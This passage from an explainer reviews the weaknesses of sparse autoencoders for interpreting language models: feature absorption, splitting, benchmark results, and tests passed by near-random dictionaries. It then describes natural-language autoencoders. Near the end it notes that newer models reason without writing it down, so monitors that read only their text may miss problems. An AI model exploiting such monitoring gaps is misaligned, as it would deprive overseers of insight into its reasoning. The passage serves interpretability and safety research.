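Other groups trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and on open models. As the method spread, so did evidence of its failures.

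### What the dictionaries miss

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activity unexplained, and adding entries had diminishing returns. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million active entries.

Another way to measure the remainder is to replace the model's real activity with the reconstruction and see how much worse it predicts text. In the one-layer model, the 4,096-entry dictionary kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and the largest kept 94.5%. Such percentages can make a reconstruction look better than it is because they compare it with deleting the layer. If a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 without the layer, the dictionary keeps 95% of the layer's contribution. But the 0.4 increase in loss may be larger than the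 reduction achieved by years of progress in language models.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, expressed the loss in terms of training compute. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it about as good as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from published scaling curves, and it covers only one layer. Tracing a computation through several layers would take several autoencoders, and their errors could add up.

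Entries also split as the dictionary grows. The 512-entry dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three, which respond mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 that encodes ordinary text. A larger one had many more. These distinctions are real, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of the same features. If so, the number of entries doesn't measure how many concepts the network has.

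A more troublesome fault is absorption, in which an entry for a general concept stops responding to particular cases of it. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and every dog activates both. With one entry for each direction, the penalty for a dog is 1 + 1 = 2. Training can instead point the "dog" entry halfway between the two directions and give it the value 1.41, which keeps the reconstruction perfect and reduces the penalty to 1.41. The "animal" entry must then stay at zero for dogs, so anyone who uses it to detect animals will miss every dog.

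*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also describes hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few entries mixes correlated features. For instance, if "dog" has no entry of its own, the "animal" direction shifts towards "dog" because that reduces the average error.

Finally, the dictionary depends on the random numbers that training starts from. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. Some entries are more stable. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start and found an Arabic-script entry whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the matching entry from the first model. But they had picked that entry because it was easy to analyse, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

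### Tests with known features

Researchers know the true feature directions in artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then gave each of four kinds of autoencoder 3,200 entries.

A design called TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three designs found almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. One matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them belonging to the most common features.

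This is a severe test because 100 dimensions are probably too few to recover every feature's value, even when all the directions are known. For these numbers, the sparse-optimisation formula k ln(M/k) gives about 102, before multiplying by its constant. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the directions could still be learned when the features were equally common, so the data don't explain the other designs' failure in that case.

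Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has more dimensions to spare. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and the same formula gives 210. It also includes features that tend to occur together and features that occur only with a more general one, as "dog" does with "animal". They trained autoencoders with 4,096 entries, because dictionaries trained on real networks probably also have fewer entries than there are features.

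Each entry received an F1 score as a detector of its closest feature. F1 is 1 only if the detector has no false alarms and misses nothing. The best design averaged about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The probes had the advantage of labels, but their scores show that a linear readout could extract the information about those features.

The best design for detecting features and the best design for reconstruction were each poor at the other task. The latter picks dictionary entries one at a time to fit whatever error remains. As the researchers increased the overlap between feature directions, its reconstructions improved, but its entries matched the true features less well. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions.

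### Directions held near random

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers test autoencoders indirectly. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an autoencoder could pass these tests without learning its directions properly. They used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, to train ordinary autoencoders and versions in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

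| Test | Fully trained | Held near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from a short description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, for example, the researchers edit the entries for "Paris" so that the model outputs Japan as the city's country but still outputs French as the language its people speak.

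These directions were not really random, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, so training could still change the directions substantially. With the directions completely frozen, the variance explained fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But even in these autoencoders, a single entry could detect a concept about as well as one in a fully trained autoencoder. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

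The experiment shows that good scores on these tests don't establish that an autoencoder has found a network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders in general, and suggest requiring new designs to beat the restricted versions by a clear margin.

### Is activity a sum of single directions?

Probes and sparse autoencoders both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a hidden vector is approximately a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the strength of one concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their data to satisfy this hypothesis exactly, so a breakdown of the hypothesis can't explain why their autoencoders failed. They accept that the hypothesis may not hold for every concept in a real model, and cite Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that language models arrange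 the days of the week in a circle.

On such a circle, neighbouring days are about 51° apart, and adding three days is a turn of about 154°, which takes Friday to Monday. A sparse autoencoder could cover the circle with seven entries, one per day, and reconstruct every day perfectly. Its output would be a one-hot code for the day, in which Friday is no closer to Saturday than to Tuesday. A linear probe for "Wednesday" would also work, because Wednesday's dot product with its own direction is 1 and no other day's is above 0.62. Neither result would show that the days lie on a circle. Each day can be written exactly as a weighted sum of two directions, the axes of the plane, but neither axis stands for a concept by itself.

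Bushnaq raises a different objection, that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary whose entries add up to its hidden vectors. Suppose a model represents an elephant as the sum of "large", "grey" and "has a trunk". A later layer can read "grey" along one direction and "elephant" along the sum of all three, so the model uses both concepts. Adding "elephant" to the three attributes would count each attribute twice, so a dictionary has to describe the vector either as an animal or as a set of attributes. If the three directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the sparsity penalty is 3 for the attributes and 1.73 for the animal. An autoencoder with enough entries would therefore tend to learn entries for animals and could miss the attributes.

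Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the claim, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis, that features of this kind and the connections between them account for everything a network does. A chess program may tend to bring its queen out early without any part of it representing that habit. If some of a language model's behaviour is like this, even a perfect dictionary of features would not explain that behaviour.

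Other researchers think the field gave up on interpreting individual neurons too soon. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the standard evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the network's design, and no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and most of its detailed evidence comes from image models.

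*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some support from language models. A neuron always adds the same vector to the model's activity, multiplied by how active the neuron is, and the paper reports that it rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results are compatible with the finding that many neurons respond to unrelated texts, because a neuron's effect can still be clear in each context.

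### How much a result establishes

Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for a weaker claim as evidence for a stronger one. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a feature. The table shows how each applies to the Arabic-script entry in the one-layer model.

| Claim | Evidence for the Arabic-script entry |
|---|---|
| The activity contains the information | Arabic script is 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of those that activate the entry |
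| A given kind of decoder can read it accurately | The entry's correlation with a measure of Arabic script is 0.74, which gives an R² of about 0.55 |
| The estimated direction is the right one | A second model has a similar entry |
| The reconstruction can replace the activity | The whole dictionary keeps 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction |
| The network uses the feature | Setting the entry to zero harms predictions of Arabic, and raising it produces Arabic |
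| The account explains the computation | None of these tests |

The evidence that the network uses the entry is the most convincing. Because the network has only one layer, the entry's effect on the output is almost a direct addition to the logits, so it is unlikely to affect the output in an unexpected way. The R² is modest partly because other entries cover some of the Arabic text, such as the prefix that means "the". The similar entry in the second model suggests that the direction isn't an accident of one training run, but both models learned from the same data, and both dictionaries used the same method.

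To support the last claim, an explanation has to predict something it wasn't fitted to. The circuit for nested brackets in a weight-sparse model met this standard when the researchers used it to predict a new mistake.

Establishing one claim in the table doesn't necessarily establish those above it. Changing an entry can have the expected effect even if its direction is only roughly right, as happened with the autoencoders held near their random starts. A feature can also be easy to decode even if the network doesn't use it.

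### Translating activity into text

Large research groups have since become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering models to working directly on practical safety problems.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. It works in four steps:

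1. The program records a hidden vector from a middle or late layer of a language model.
2. A copy of the model receives this vector in place of a token embedding and writes a description of it.
3. A second copy, cut off at the same layer, receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector.
4. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error, and adjusts the second copy to reduce that error further.

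A description is a series of discrete tokens, so the method passes a dense vector through a discrete code that people can already read. The text can give a low reconstruction error without making sense. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the first copy for drifting too far from how it wrote before. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and full training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

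The descriptions have helped researchers find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activity suggested that it persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the information a description reports. Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activity. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the change worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. This is evidence that the model uses the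 information, but not that the description is complete or exact.

Descriptions can also contain false details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check important findings with other methods.

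Simpler tools are still in use, such as the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that, in their tests, found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss problems. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving workable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey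 says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
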